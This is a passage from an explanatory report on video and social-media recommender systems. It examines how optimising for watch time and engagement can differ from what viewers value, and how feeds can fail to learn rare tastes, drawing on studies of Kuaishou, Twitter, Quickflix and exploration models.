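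The viewer also has less control over what plays. On a homepage with ten thumbnails, the engineer can pick out a talk on bridges in eighth place. In a full-screen feed she would have to get past seven other videos first, so the ranking has to be much more accurate. She also has to recognise the talk quickly. YouTube advises creators that viewers decide in the first seconds whether to stay, which puts a speaker who needs a minute to explain why a problem is interesting at a disadvantage.

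A single figure for watch time can be hard to interpret. Twenty seconds might mean that someone watched all of a short joke or gave up on a lecture. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) therefore proposes predicting early exits, partial viewings, completions and replays separately, along with when they happen. Services can also adjust watch time for a video's length, and the choice of adjustment can determine which video ranks higher.

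Suppose a viewer watches 12 seconds of a 15-second joke and 60 seconds of a three-minute explanation of inflation. The explanation scores five times as high on seconds watched, but the joke scores higher on the share completed, at 80% to 33%. The first measure favours long videos and the second favours short ones, and neither directly measures which video the viewer found more interesting.

Zhan and colleagues studied what they call duration bias at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. In a sample of more than 20 billion viewings, people watched longer videos for longer. Over 11 months of optimising for watch time, the feed showed longer videos increasingly often. Zhan and colleagues accept that a longer video will often hold an equally interested viewer for longer, and they want predictions to reflect that, but they object to length influencing which videos the system shows and learns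 from. Long viewings can dominate training, so that the model predicts reactions to short videos badly and recommends long ones that do not suit the viewer.

Their correction works as follows:

1. Divide the training examples into groups by video length, with equal numbers of examples in each.
2. Replace each watch time with its rank within its group. If 85% of viewings of three-minute videos end before 60 seconds, a 60-second viewing of the explanation becomes 0.85.
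3. Train one model on all the groups to predict this rank for a given viewer and video.
4. To score a new video, predict its rank and look up how many seconds that rank represents for videos of that length.

The model has to predict whether a viewer will watch for an unusually long time given the video's length, so it cannot do well just by learning that people watch long videos for longer. The last step converts the prediction back into seconds, so longer videos keep some of their advantage.

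Zhan and colleagues compared the correction with a model that predicted seconds directly. In a 24-hour test, each method served 5% of Kuaishou's users, or more than 15 million people. The correction increased watch time by 0.746%, compared with about 0.1% for a typical improvement to the system. Likes, follows, shares and comments showed no clear change. Removing the bias therefore served the company's own goal, and Kuaishou adopted the method. The test was too short to show whether people came back more often, and it did not measure whether they preferred what they saw.

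The bias at Kuaishou favoured longer videos, but not necessarily demanding ones such as lectures. A long video on such a service may last only a few minutes.

Other adjustments can go too far the other way. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) examines what two common ones assume. The share completed is a fair measure of interest only if interested viewers watch the same proportion of a video at every length, and uninterested viewers do too. That seems unlikely, because even an enthusiast may stop an hour-long talk halfway through. The other measure is

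(watch time − average for videos of that length) / standard deviation for that length.

This adjustment is fair only if people's interest in videos has the same average and varies by the same amount at every length. If people usually liked three-minute explanations more than 15-second jokes, the adjustment would hide that preference by giving both groups the same average.

*CREAD* finds that the method from Kuaishou is less accurate for uncommon watch times than for common ones. It may therefore be less accurate for a person who watches to the end of a video that nearly everyone else skips.

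### Are the most engaging posts worse?

Many people who have worked on ranking believe that posts with high predicted engagement tend to be low quality. Several participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper had found this relationship on their own platforms and considered it a serious problem. They found it strongest for sharing, and for posts about politics and health.

Most of the public evidence comes from Facebook. A leaked analysis from 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score low on the company's own measure of quality. Another, from 2020, found that the posts with the widest reach drew more "bad for the world" and fewer "good for the world" answers in user surveys than the average post. When Facebook began publishing lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links, the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have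 worked on platform safety, found that 60% to 80% of them failed a basic check in 2021 and 2022, for example because they came from anonymous accounts or copied other people's work.

These measures detect spam, copying, clickbait and falsehood, but they don't assess difficulty. A careful lecture could pass them all and still rank below an honest, well-made comedy sketch that more people want to watch. The evidence is therefore much more relevant to the complaint about sensational material than to the one about demanding material, and most of it concerns posts and links rather than long videos.

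Cunningham explains the pattern with an analogy. If people bought apples on looks alone, shops would end up selling beautiful apples with little taste. Engagement captures a person's immediate reaction, which is a reasonable guide to how good a joke is but a poor guide to whether a news story is true. Publishers who do not care about truth can also choose from a wider range of headlines, so they can find more exciting ones.

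He works this out in a small model. Each headline has a level of interest s. A reader who clicks gains s if the publisher is honest and nothing if it is not. Dishonest publishers crowd towards the most interesting headlines until readers become suspicious enough that all the headlines they use attract clicks at the same rate. In this equilibrium, every headline below some level κ is true, and above it

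share of false headlines = 1 − κ / s.

Half the headlines are false at twice the level κ, and three-quarters are false at four times κ. Readers in this model discount exciting headlines by the right amount on average, but they cannot tell which ones are false, so their clicks do not filter out the false ones.

Measuring the relationship between quality and engagement is hard because analysts often have data only on posts that the feed showed. For example, a collection might contain equal numbers of four kinds of post: engaging and good, engaging and bad, dull and good, and dull and bad. Quality and engagement are then unrelated. If the feed ranks by both and drops only the posts that are dull and bad, half of the remaining engaging posts are good, but all of the remaining dull ones are. An analyst looking at the feed would conclude that engaging posts tend to be worse, although the feed itself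 produced the pattern. Cunningham notes that it is unclear whether the leaked 2019 Facebook analysis covered all available posts or only those that people saw. The workshop participants knew about this problem and still thought the underlying relationship was negative, but much of their evidence is private.

However, turning off engagement ranking has sometimes led people to see more bad material. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. The ranked feeds also contained terms that demoted such material, which may account for the whole difference.

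Goodrow denies that the pattern holds on YouTube for "borderline" content, the company's term for videos that come close to breaking its rules. He wrote in 2021 that YouTube had no evidence that such videos were more engaging on average, and that videos claiming the Earth is flat got far fewer views than those saying it is round. But YouTube had been demoting borderline videos since 2019, which would have lowered their views. Total views also depend on how often the feed shows a video, so they are not a reliable measure of how people react once they see it.

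## Why watching is weak evidence of what a viewer values

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that people's choices show what they want. Anyone who takes the nurse's hour of swiping as proof that he wanted the clips is relying on this idea. Stated preference is what people say they want. Researchers disagree about which to trust when the two conflict.

### An impulsive and a reflective process

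Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. In their model, the platform has no profit motive and only wants to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive process and a reflective one share control of a visit. The impulsive process comes first. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to the user's impulses and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the user decides on reflection whether to stay. After each item, the user still wants more on reflection with probability q, and has had enough with probability 1 − q. Until the user has had enough, items are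 worth v each on average. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which would have been worth W.

A visit therefore has two parts:

1. The user wants to be there for an average of 1 / (1 − q) items, and gains v − W from each.
2. The user has had enough but carries on for as long as the items keep appealing to the impulsive process. This adds an average of p / (1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back.

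Adding the two parts gives

expected items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

Moreish content makes a visit longer and less valuable to the viewer. Viewers also use the reflective process to decide whether to visit at all, and they stay away if they expect the visit to have negative value.

### How engagement can rise while value falls

In this invented example, W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average. Only the moreishness of the content changes.

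| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Extra items | Total items | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | No visit | No visit | 0 | 0 |

A company that judged changes by visit length would approve every step from the first row to the fourth. At 0.92 a visit would be worth −1.5, so the user abruptly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

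The length of a visit can't show which kind of change occurred. If better content raised q from 0.8 to 8/9 and had no moreishness, visits would also last nine items, but they would be worth 18 to the user instead of 6.

Some moreishness can be good for the user, because gripping items are often more enjoyable. Suppose v is 3 + p in the same example. The value of a visit then peaks at about 11.5, when p is about 0.55 and the visit lasts just over six items. Visits can keep getting longer past that point, up to nearly 20 items, but their value falls to zero.

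Most feeds mix several kinds of content. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a random mixture behaves like a single source with the average p, q and v. The nurse's feed, for example, might draw on clips (p = 0.95, v = 2) and equally short excerpts from the philosophy series (p = 0.05, v = 4), with q at 0.8 for both. He would avoid a feed of clips alone, because he would expect to spend the whole evening on it. A feed of excerpts alone would be worth about 15 to him, and he would leave after about five. A feed with about one excerpt in ten would keep him longest among those he would still choose to open. His visits would last 11 items and be worth almost nothing to him, but the excerpts would give him a reason to open the app.

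That result depends on the company caring only about how long visits last. A company that also counts visits could notice the nurse staying away on evenings when he has something slightly better to do. But the model assumes that he correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. If he expects to watch five items and always watches 11, he may keep coming back even though the visits leave him worse off. The model also leaves out habit, which could keep him coming back too.

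Interface design can change p without any change to the videos. Autoplay raises it, because the viewer no longer has to stop and choose. A row of thumbnails requires a choice, but each extra thumbnail makes it more likely that one will appeal to the viewer's impulses. Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement usually takes more options than is best for the user, though they also construct a case where it takes fewer.

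### When engagement is a good guide

A viewer can also watch more and gain less without acting on impulse. Suppose the retired engineer wants to understand a bridge failure, and two videos worth 4 each explain it fully. She gets 8 units of value for 2 units of time, a net gain of 6. Now suppose the maker pads the same explanation out to five videos worth 1.6 each, making it longer but no more demanding. She still gets 8 units of value but spends 5 units of time, so her net gain falls to 3. Her viewing time has more than doubled, and she chose to watch every minute because she wanted the answer.

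Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways in which the content that maximises engagement can be worse for the user than the best available: it is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. It follows that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value per item. If p is never above α, and v is always within β of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

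2β × (items per visit with the best content) + α(v₀ + β) / (1 − α).

With v₀ at 3, α and β both at 0.1 and a five-item visit, the loss is at most about 1.3 out of a total value of about 10. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, the limit rises to 14, more than the whole visit is worth, so the formula gives no useful guarantee.

The engineer probably meets the first condition, since she watches bridge talks for reasons she would endorse. The second condition is less likely to hold on a service that offers both lectures and clips, because a viewer can get much more from a minute of one than from a minute of the other.

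### Highbrow films that wait on the shelf

In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied subscribers to Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Each subscriber kept a ranked list of films to rent, and those on the most popular plan could hold three at a time for as long as they liked with no late fees. Subscribers therefore chose films days or weeks ahead, then chose again among the ones they had at home when they sat down to watch.

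The researchers distinguished "should" films, which offer mainly long-term benefits, from "want" films, which offer mainly immediate pleasure. Volunteers, 145 in total, rated 500 of the films, and the researchers used genre, age and other features to estimate scores for the rest of the 17,258-title catalogue. The strongest "should" film was an Oscar-winning 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea, and the strongest "want" film was a violent science-fiction horror film.

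They then examined 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months in 2006. The same customer kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation (a measure of spread) it scored higher as a "should" film, which is a few hours on an average rental of 12 days. The wartime documentary would stay in the house about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

Milkman and colleagues also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first in 13.3% of pairs when the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and in 11.3% when it was less of one.

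Instead of procrastinating, a person might sensibly be keeping a serious film for the rare evening when it suits their mood. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because the delay shrank as customers rented more films, which suggests that people were correcting a mistake. They also asked 121 people why they had returned films out of order. About 65% said the "want" film was more appealing when the time came, and 31% said they were saving the "should" film for the right mood. The second group is large enough that waiting for the right mood probably accounts for some of the delay.

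The study supports one part of the case against relying on behaviour. People rank films differently when they choose what to watch later, and a feed mostly records what they choose to watch now. But the effect was small, and 45% of the customers whom the researchers could analyse individually showed no such tendency or the opposite one. The researchers also didn't ask customers whether they were glad they had watched the documentaries. The ratings measured long-term benefit, which is related to difficulty but distinct from it.

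A feed might make the effect larger. The DVD stayed by the television until the customer watched it or gave up, but a lecture that the nurse swipes past is gone, and the system may treat the swipe as a reason not to show him another. A feed might instead make the effect smaller, because a 20-minute lecture takes less time than a feature film.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's feed showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed.

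Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the author's emotions and their own, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. Because every participant judged both sets, differences between people cannot explain the results. The newest-first tweets also control for whom people follow, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets however the feed ranks them.

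The differences below are in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning more in the engagement-ranked feed.

| What participants judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
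| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-ranked feed overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the newest-first feed. The overall preference was surprisingly small, given that Twitter's own tests had found that ranking greatly increased use of the service. The ranking clearly conflicted with participants' preferences only on political tweets, so the results do not show that engagement ranking generally serves people worse than showing the newest posts first. The study also did not measure how demanding the tweets were.

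Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preference. They scored each person's roughly 20 tweets 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the person wanted to see such tweets, was indifferent or did not want to see them. They kept the ten highest and broke ties at random. The tweets in this feed were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-ranked one, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

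People may therefore want to hear mostly from their own side even on reflection, so a feed that follows stated preferences could narrow what they see. In a further simulation, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. Both simulations drew on only about 20 tweets, and the engagement ranking had already selected half of them. A platform with millions of posts might have civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome.

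*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study that Stanford HAI summarised, distinguishes between kinds of behaviour. It correlates each X user's stated values with the values expressed in posts, on a scale from −1 (a perfect mismatch) to 1 (a perfect match). The correlation was 0.30 for the posts available from accounts the user followed and −0.15 for the values that the For You ranking promoted.

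Participants' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the person's party. Replies scored 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Behaviour is thus better evidence of what people value when they are endorsing a post than when they may be arguing with it. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they did not test whether replies cause the mismatch between the ranking and participants' values. In a repeat of the study, the ranking's score was slightly positive for Republicans, so the mismatch may not affect everyone.

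### Do people just say what sounds good?

Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, because people can say they want something without having to act on it. A person may tell a researcher that they want documentaries because it sounds respectable, or because they guess the researcher hopes to hear it. The nurse may like to think of himself as someone who studies philosophy but have little desire to study it. If so, he would stop opening a feed full of lectures, even though it suited his description of himself.

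Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem by asking 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24 to build a news feed for an imaginary person, which gave them less reason to make themselves look good. Participants still chose more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and they considered the feeds they built more satisfying. But people may recommend worthier things to others than they want for themselves. The study also deliberately excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so it cannot show how common a mismatch is.

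People can also describe what they want sincerely but incompletely. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered how much sarcasm they can stand. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe a feed they wanted, then randomly assigned them either to be interviewed by an AI system or to revise the description themselves with similar instructions. The system then built feeds from real posts on Bluesky, a social network that lets users design feeds. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, and 29% preferred the old one. Among those who revised the description themselves, preferences split almost evenly. People who dislike a feed they asked for may therefore have described it badly.

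### Telling regret from self-presentation

One way to test for self-presentation is to give people what they say they would ideally choose and see how they feel afterwards. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained one model to predict each answer. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each received an article chosen for them by the actual-preference model, one chosen for them by the ideal-preference model, or a random one. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal.

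Among the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles, 52% chose to read the "actual" recommendation and 40% the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read the article they had been recommended, whatever they had chosen. On seven-point scales, readers of the "actual" articles reported more enjoyment (4.02 against 3.52), but readers of the "ideal" ones agreed more strongly that the article had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that their time was well spent (4.26 against 3.87). Readers of the "ideal" articles also said they would pay 19% more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

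Self-presentation alone doesn't easily explain these answers. People who only wanted to look serious would have had reason to say they enjoyed the worthier articles more, but participants said they enjoyed them less. However, people may call reading about personal finance "time well spent" because they think they ought to. Khambatta and colleagues also measured what people said they would pay and whether they expected to return, not real payments or visits, and each person read only one article.

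Actions that require viewers to give something up are stronger evidence of what they value. A documentary at the top of a Quickflix customer's list took up one of three places at home. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at people who choose to add break reminders to their feeds. If many of them leave as soon as a reminder appears, the impulsive process was probably keeping them there. If more people add reminders as a company increases engagement, the company may be making its service worse for them. A fall in the number of visits as each visit gets longer would also suggest this. Some platforms already use survey answers in ranking, but Kleinberg and colleagues would also use them to check whether people rate long visits higher or lower than short ones.

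A fuller test would let the nurse choose each morning between clips and philosophy for that evening. The service would follow his choice on a random half of the evenings and show its usual feed on the others. The next day it would ask him how he felt about the evening, and once a month it would let him cancel privately. If he kept the arrangement for a year and was happier after the evenings when the service followed his choice, self-presentation would be a poor explanation for his choices. If he cancelled at the first opportunity, he may have liked the idea of the philosophy series more than the series itself, or he may have been too tired for it after work.

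## How a feed can fail to learn a minority taste

The nurse's feed has plenty of evidence about what he does after a night shift, but that evidence is hard to interpret. The retired engineer's problem may be simpler. If her feed has never shown her a talk on bridge failures, her history contains no evidence of how she would react to one.

### Low estimates can go uncorrected

Suppose a ranking model predicts that the engineer will watch such a talk for 0.3 minutes per impression, the typical viewer's figure in the earlier example, when her true figure is 2. Hundreds of other videos have higher predictions, so the feed doesn't show her the talk. When the company retrains the model, her new data cover only the videos she saw, so the prediction barely changes and the feed still leaves the talk out.

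If the model overestimates how much a viewer will enjoy celebrity gossip, the feed shows her some, she swipes it away, and the next round of training lowers the prediction. Underestimates tend to persist because a system that shows only its top predictions gets no reactions to the videos it ranks too low.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a closed feedback loop in which the system and the user reinforce each other's choices and much of the catalogue stays undiscovered. Its proposed remedy is exploration, which means showing users items of uncertain appeal to learn from their reactions.

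The feed can also get evidence from outside the loop if the engineer searches for a talk or follows an engineering society's channel. It can also infer her taste from other viewers, if people with histories like hers have watched bridge talks to the end. The feed is therefore most likely to fail to learn a taste that few people share and that has little connection with anything else they watch.

Even after a viewer finds a demanding talk, the feed may respond weakly. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) followed chains of 50 recommendations under different simulated viewing times. It found that differences of 3 to 60 seconds in watch time caused large and lasting changes in later recommendations. But when watch time depended on the simulated viewer's interest, recommendations improved much less for narrow topics, such as the South China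 Sea dispute, than for broad ones, such as China in general. YouTube may simply have had fewer videos on the narrow topics to recommend.

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more often than users' tastes warrant. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) notes that recommenders often show popular items far more often than even their popularity would justify, which amplifies a bias already in the data. One cause is that the audience for a film seen by millions includes fans of almost every kind of film, so a system that recommends what fans of a given film also watched will keep recommending the popular one. Each extra showing then brings in more reactions to that film, while the system still has little data on films few people have seen.

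*Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommendation* (2020) used public data on film ratings and music listening, and divided users into three groups by how much they favoured popular items. All three groups had rated many items that were less popular. Yet one older, standard method, which recommends items similar to those a user already likes, drew almost 100% of its recommendations from the most popular category, even for the users with the most niche tastes. Large services now use much more capable models, so how well they serve such users needs to be measured separately.

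### Two slots and two kinds of user

A feed might learn too little about minority tastes even if its engineers understood the feedback loop perfectly, because learning about those tastes reduces engagement. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) use a model to find out when the learning is worth the lost engagement.

In the model, each user visits repeatedly, and the feed fills two slots on each visit. It can show popular items, which everyone likes, or niche items. A share p of users are niche types, who value a niche item at (1 − p)/p. Everyone else values it at −1, which is worse than the 0 they get from leaving. At first, the feed has no information about which users are niche types.

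Suppose a popular item is worth 1 and 5% of users are niche types, who each value a niche item at 0.95/0.05 = 19. The other 95% value it at −1, so its average value is 0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 1 = 0. A system that used only average values would always rank a niche item below a popular one.

People do not always pick the item they usually like best, so the model adds a random amount to the value of each option on each visit. This produces the logit rule, a standard formula in economics for choices between options:

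chance of choosing an item = e^(its value) / (1 + sum of e^(value) for both items).

The 1 in the denominator represents the user's option to leave. Engagement is the chance that the user chooses either item. Utility, the average value of a visit, is the natural logarithm of the same denominator. For example, with two popular items, engagement is 2e / (1 + 2e), or 0.845.

| What the feed shows | Engagement, other 95% | Utility, other 95% | Engagement, niche 5% | Utility, niche 5% |
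|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | 0.845 | 1.86 | 0.845 | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | 0.755 | 1.41 | Almost 1 | About 19 |

Replacing one popular item with a niche one makes most users somewhat worse off and a few far better off. Over a single visit, the swap lowers average engagement by 9% but raises average utility by 23%.

Engagement and utility diverge because engagement, the chance that a viewer chooses something, cannot exceed 100%, while the utility she gets from a visit has no upper limit. A viewer with niche tastes already had an 84.5% chance of choosing something when both items were popular. Finding an item she loves can therefore raise engagement by at most 15.5 percentage points, however much she loves it.

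Watch time is a better measure in this respect, because it distinguishes a viewer who stays for an hour from one who stays for a minute. But it also has an upper limit, since the engineer cannot watch more than the whole of a talk. A talk that changes how she understands her profession may be no longer than one that merely passes the time.

### How rare a taste can be before exploring stops paying

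Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar's first theorem concerns a platform that maximises engagement over all visits. If p is small enough, the platform does best by never showing niche items to anyone, so it never learns who the niche types are.

In the 5% example, testing every user with one niche item lowers engagement among the other 95% by 0.089 on that visit. A few of those users choose the niche item anyway and need a second test, which brings the total loss to about 0.093 per user. Each niche user the platform finds then adds 0.155 to engagement on every later visit, or 0.0078 averaged over all users. The gain makes up for the loss after 0.093 / 0.0078, or about 12 visits.

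For rarer tastes, the loss stays about the same and the benefit shrinks. If one user in 1,000 is a niche type, it takes about 630 visits to make up the loss. At one in 100,000, the figure used earlier for talks on bridge failures, it takes about 63,000, more than most people will ever make.

Besbes and colleagues propose an exploring policy called PEAR, which first shows each user one popular and one niche item and uses their choices to tell niche users from the rest. In the 5% example this is quick, because a niche user picks the niche item almost every time, while anyone else picks it on only 9% of visits. Users who turn out not to have niche tastes go back to seeing popular items.

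The results depend on the discount factor, which is how much the platform values engagement on the next visit relative to engagement now. Besbes and colleagues compared PEAR with showing only popular items, for tastes so rare that p is close to zero:

| Platform | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic (only the current visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

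A patient platform could therefore make its users much better off while losing almost no engagement. But PEAR would still reduce engagement slightly, so a company that approved only changes that raised engagement would reject it.

When 5% of users are niche types, the same formulas show PEAR instead raising engagement by about 0.8% at a discount factor of 0.99, so a company that cared only about engagement would adopt it. The break-even share is roughly 0.6% of users. The model therefore predicts that a company will neglect a taste only when the taste is very rare or the company is impatient. The launch tests described earlier last only a week or two, which could make a company behave as if it were impatient.

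Real feeds also start with more information than the one in the model. Perhaps one person in 100,000 wants talks on bridge failures, but among people who already watch engineering videos the share might be one in 20. A feed that tested the talks only on that group would make up for the losses from testing in about 12 visits. The engineer's chance of being shown the talks therefore depends on how much her other viewing reveals about her tastes.

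PEAR loses little engagement partly because it shows more than one item at a time, so a user who dislikes the niche item can choose the popular one beside it. With a single slot, replacing a popular item with a niche one would cut an ordinary user's engagement from 0.731 to 0.269. This suggests that each test of a niche item loses more engagement in a full-screen feed than on a homepage of thumbnails. But a viewer can swipe away a video they dislike in a second or two, which limits the loss unless several bad videos come in a row.

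### Are rarer tastes stronger?

Setting the value at (1 − p)/p is a strong assumption. It means that an item matching a taste shared by one person in 1,000 gives each of those people 999 times as much value as a popular item does. Their total gain stays about the same however few of them there are, so the utility figures in the table remain large even for very rare tastes.

Finding niche types raises average utility much less when their tastes are weaker. If the niche types in the 5% example valued a niche item at 3 instead of 19, and the feed kept one slot for it, finding them would raise average utility by at most about 3.5%, compared with about 46% under the original assumption. Each niche type would still be better off by 70%, so being overlooked could be a serious loss for them even if it lowered average utility only slightly.

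Research on television gives little support for the idea that smaller audiences care more. Barwise and Ehrenberg (1987), in *The Liking and Viewing of Regular TV Series*, found that viewers of series with small audiences liked them somewhat less than viewers of popular series liked theirs. Researchers call this "double jeopardy", because a less popular product has fewer customers, who are also less attached to it. According to ARF's *Current Issue Summary*, Harsh Taneja of the University of Illinois found strong evidence against the similar belief that niche websites have especially loyal audiences.

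Demanding programmes were a partial exception, since viewers tended to like them slightly more, so demanding and niche content differ here too. But this slight difference is far smaller than a doubling of value each time the audience halves. Television in 1987 offered few programmes as specialised as a talk on a single bridge collapse, so the research is weak evidence about the rarest tastes.

Data from recommenders fit the assumption somewhat better. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) examined several public datasets and classed users as niche if the items they chose were less popular, on average, than the median user's. These users were more likely than others to be highly active. They may care more, or they may just watch so much that they run out of hits and move on to less popular items.

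Rarer tastes are therefore unlikely to be stronger in exactly the proportion the model assumes. But some rare tastes are very strong, and a feed would have difficulty identifying them in advance.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

A model can show that a feed might supply too little of something, but testing whether a real feed does so requires changing what the feed shows. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied an experiment that did this by accident. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video services recruited 28 celebrities to record clips, most of them under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the service added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. The bonus ended once a user had received one clip.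 The average user received about 400 videos a day, so the change affected at most about one video in 400.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the group with the bonus and 100,000 from the rest. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the bonus group, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the campaign, total use remained 0.8% to 1% higher for about six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

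Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. In their account, the feed had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, and ordinary viewing gave the system too little evidence to correct this, a situation they call an "inaction zone". The clips produced reactions that the system would not otherwise have recorded, and it adjusted its predictions. The mix of videos did change, and much of the change lasted after the bonus ended.

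| Category | Share of feed without the bonus | Relative change, campaign week | Relative change, next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Education | 0.79% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Humanities | 0.77% | No clear change | −0.75% |
| Current affairs and news | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Reading and books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

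The randomisation gives strong reason to believe that the bonus increased use. The bonus showed no effect on users who never opened the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., or on live-stream viewing, which it did not cover.

The explanation is less certain. Only 18.5% of the group with the bonus received a reminder clip, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the bonus affected only the people who received a clip because of it, their late-night use rose by 93%, which is a large effect for one short video. Luo and colleagues considered whether the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content. They note that a category's share of the feed grew more if celebrity fans had often seen it before the campaign, whereas users became more likely to play recommended videos in nearly all categories, regardless of what those fans had seen. They accept that the clips could also have strengthened people's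 attachment to the service in general.

Some details fit Luo and colleagues' account poorly. Games gained more than celebrity entertainment, and most of the gain in celebrity entertainment disappeared after the campaign. People who stay up later may also see more of whatever the feed usually shows at night, which could raise the share of games without any change in the system's predictions about those users. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are in that direction but are too imprecise to be strong evidence.

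The experiment is still good evidence that a feed can settle on a mix of content other than the one people would use most, and that a very small intervention can change that mix. It does not show that the feed undersupplied demanding content, because it involved celebrity clips, which are easy to watch and have a large audience.

If anything, the side effects were bad for people with more demanding tastes. Over the next eight weeks, the average user in the group with the bonus saw less than 1% fewer videos about books, despite using the app more. The change was tiny, but exploration takes up space in the feed, so a company that explores celebrity clips may learn more about celebrity fans and less about people who like books.

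### Exploration on working services

Showing people random unfamiliar videos is the simplest form of exploration, and it can fail. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, tested it on the video feed of Taobao, a shopping service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. They called a category unfamiliar if a user had not seen it for 15 days. Such categories made up only 6.2% of what the feed showed. When they added randomly chosen videos from these categories to the pool the feed selected from, the number of newly seen categories rose by only 0.12% and total views fell by 0.17%. Neither change was statistically significant.

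Fan and colleagues blame poor predictions. The model predicted 4.2% more clicks than users made in familiar categories and 14.7% more in unfamiliar ones. A model can overestimate clicks in unfamiliar categories on average and still underestimate them for the users who would be interested. If five people in 100 would certainly click on a bridge talk and the rest never would, a model that predicted a 6% chance for everyone would overestimate total clicks by 20%, but its prediction would be far too low for the five who wanted the talk. Fan and colleagues argue that the model falls back on roughly this kind of average when it has no evidence about a particular user.

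Their solution uses videos that the model has already rated highly for a particular user but that narrowly missed a place on the screen:

1. After each ranking, the system saves the 200 highest-scoring videos that the user did not see.
2. It collects these over 30 days and keeps those from unfamiliar categories.
3. It adds up to 1,000 of them to the candidates for the user's next request, and the usual ranking decides whether any appear.

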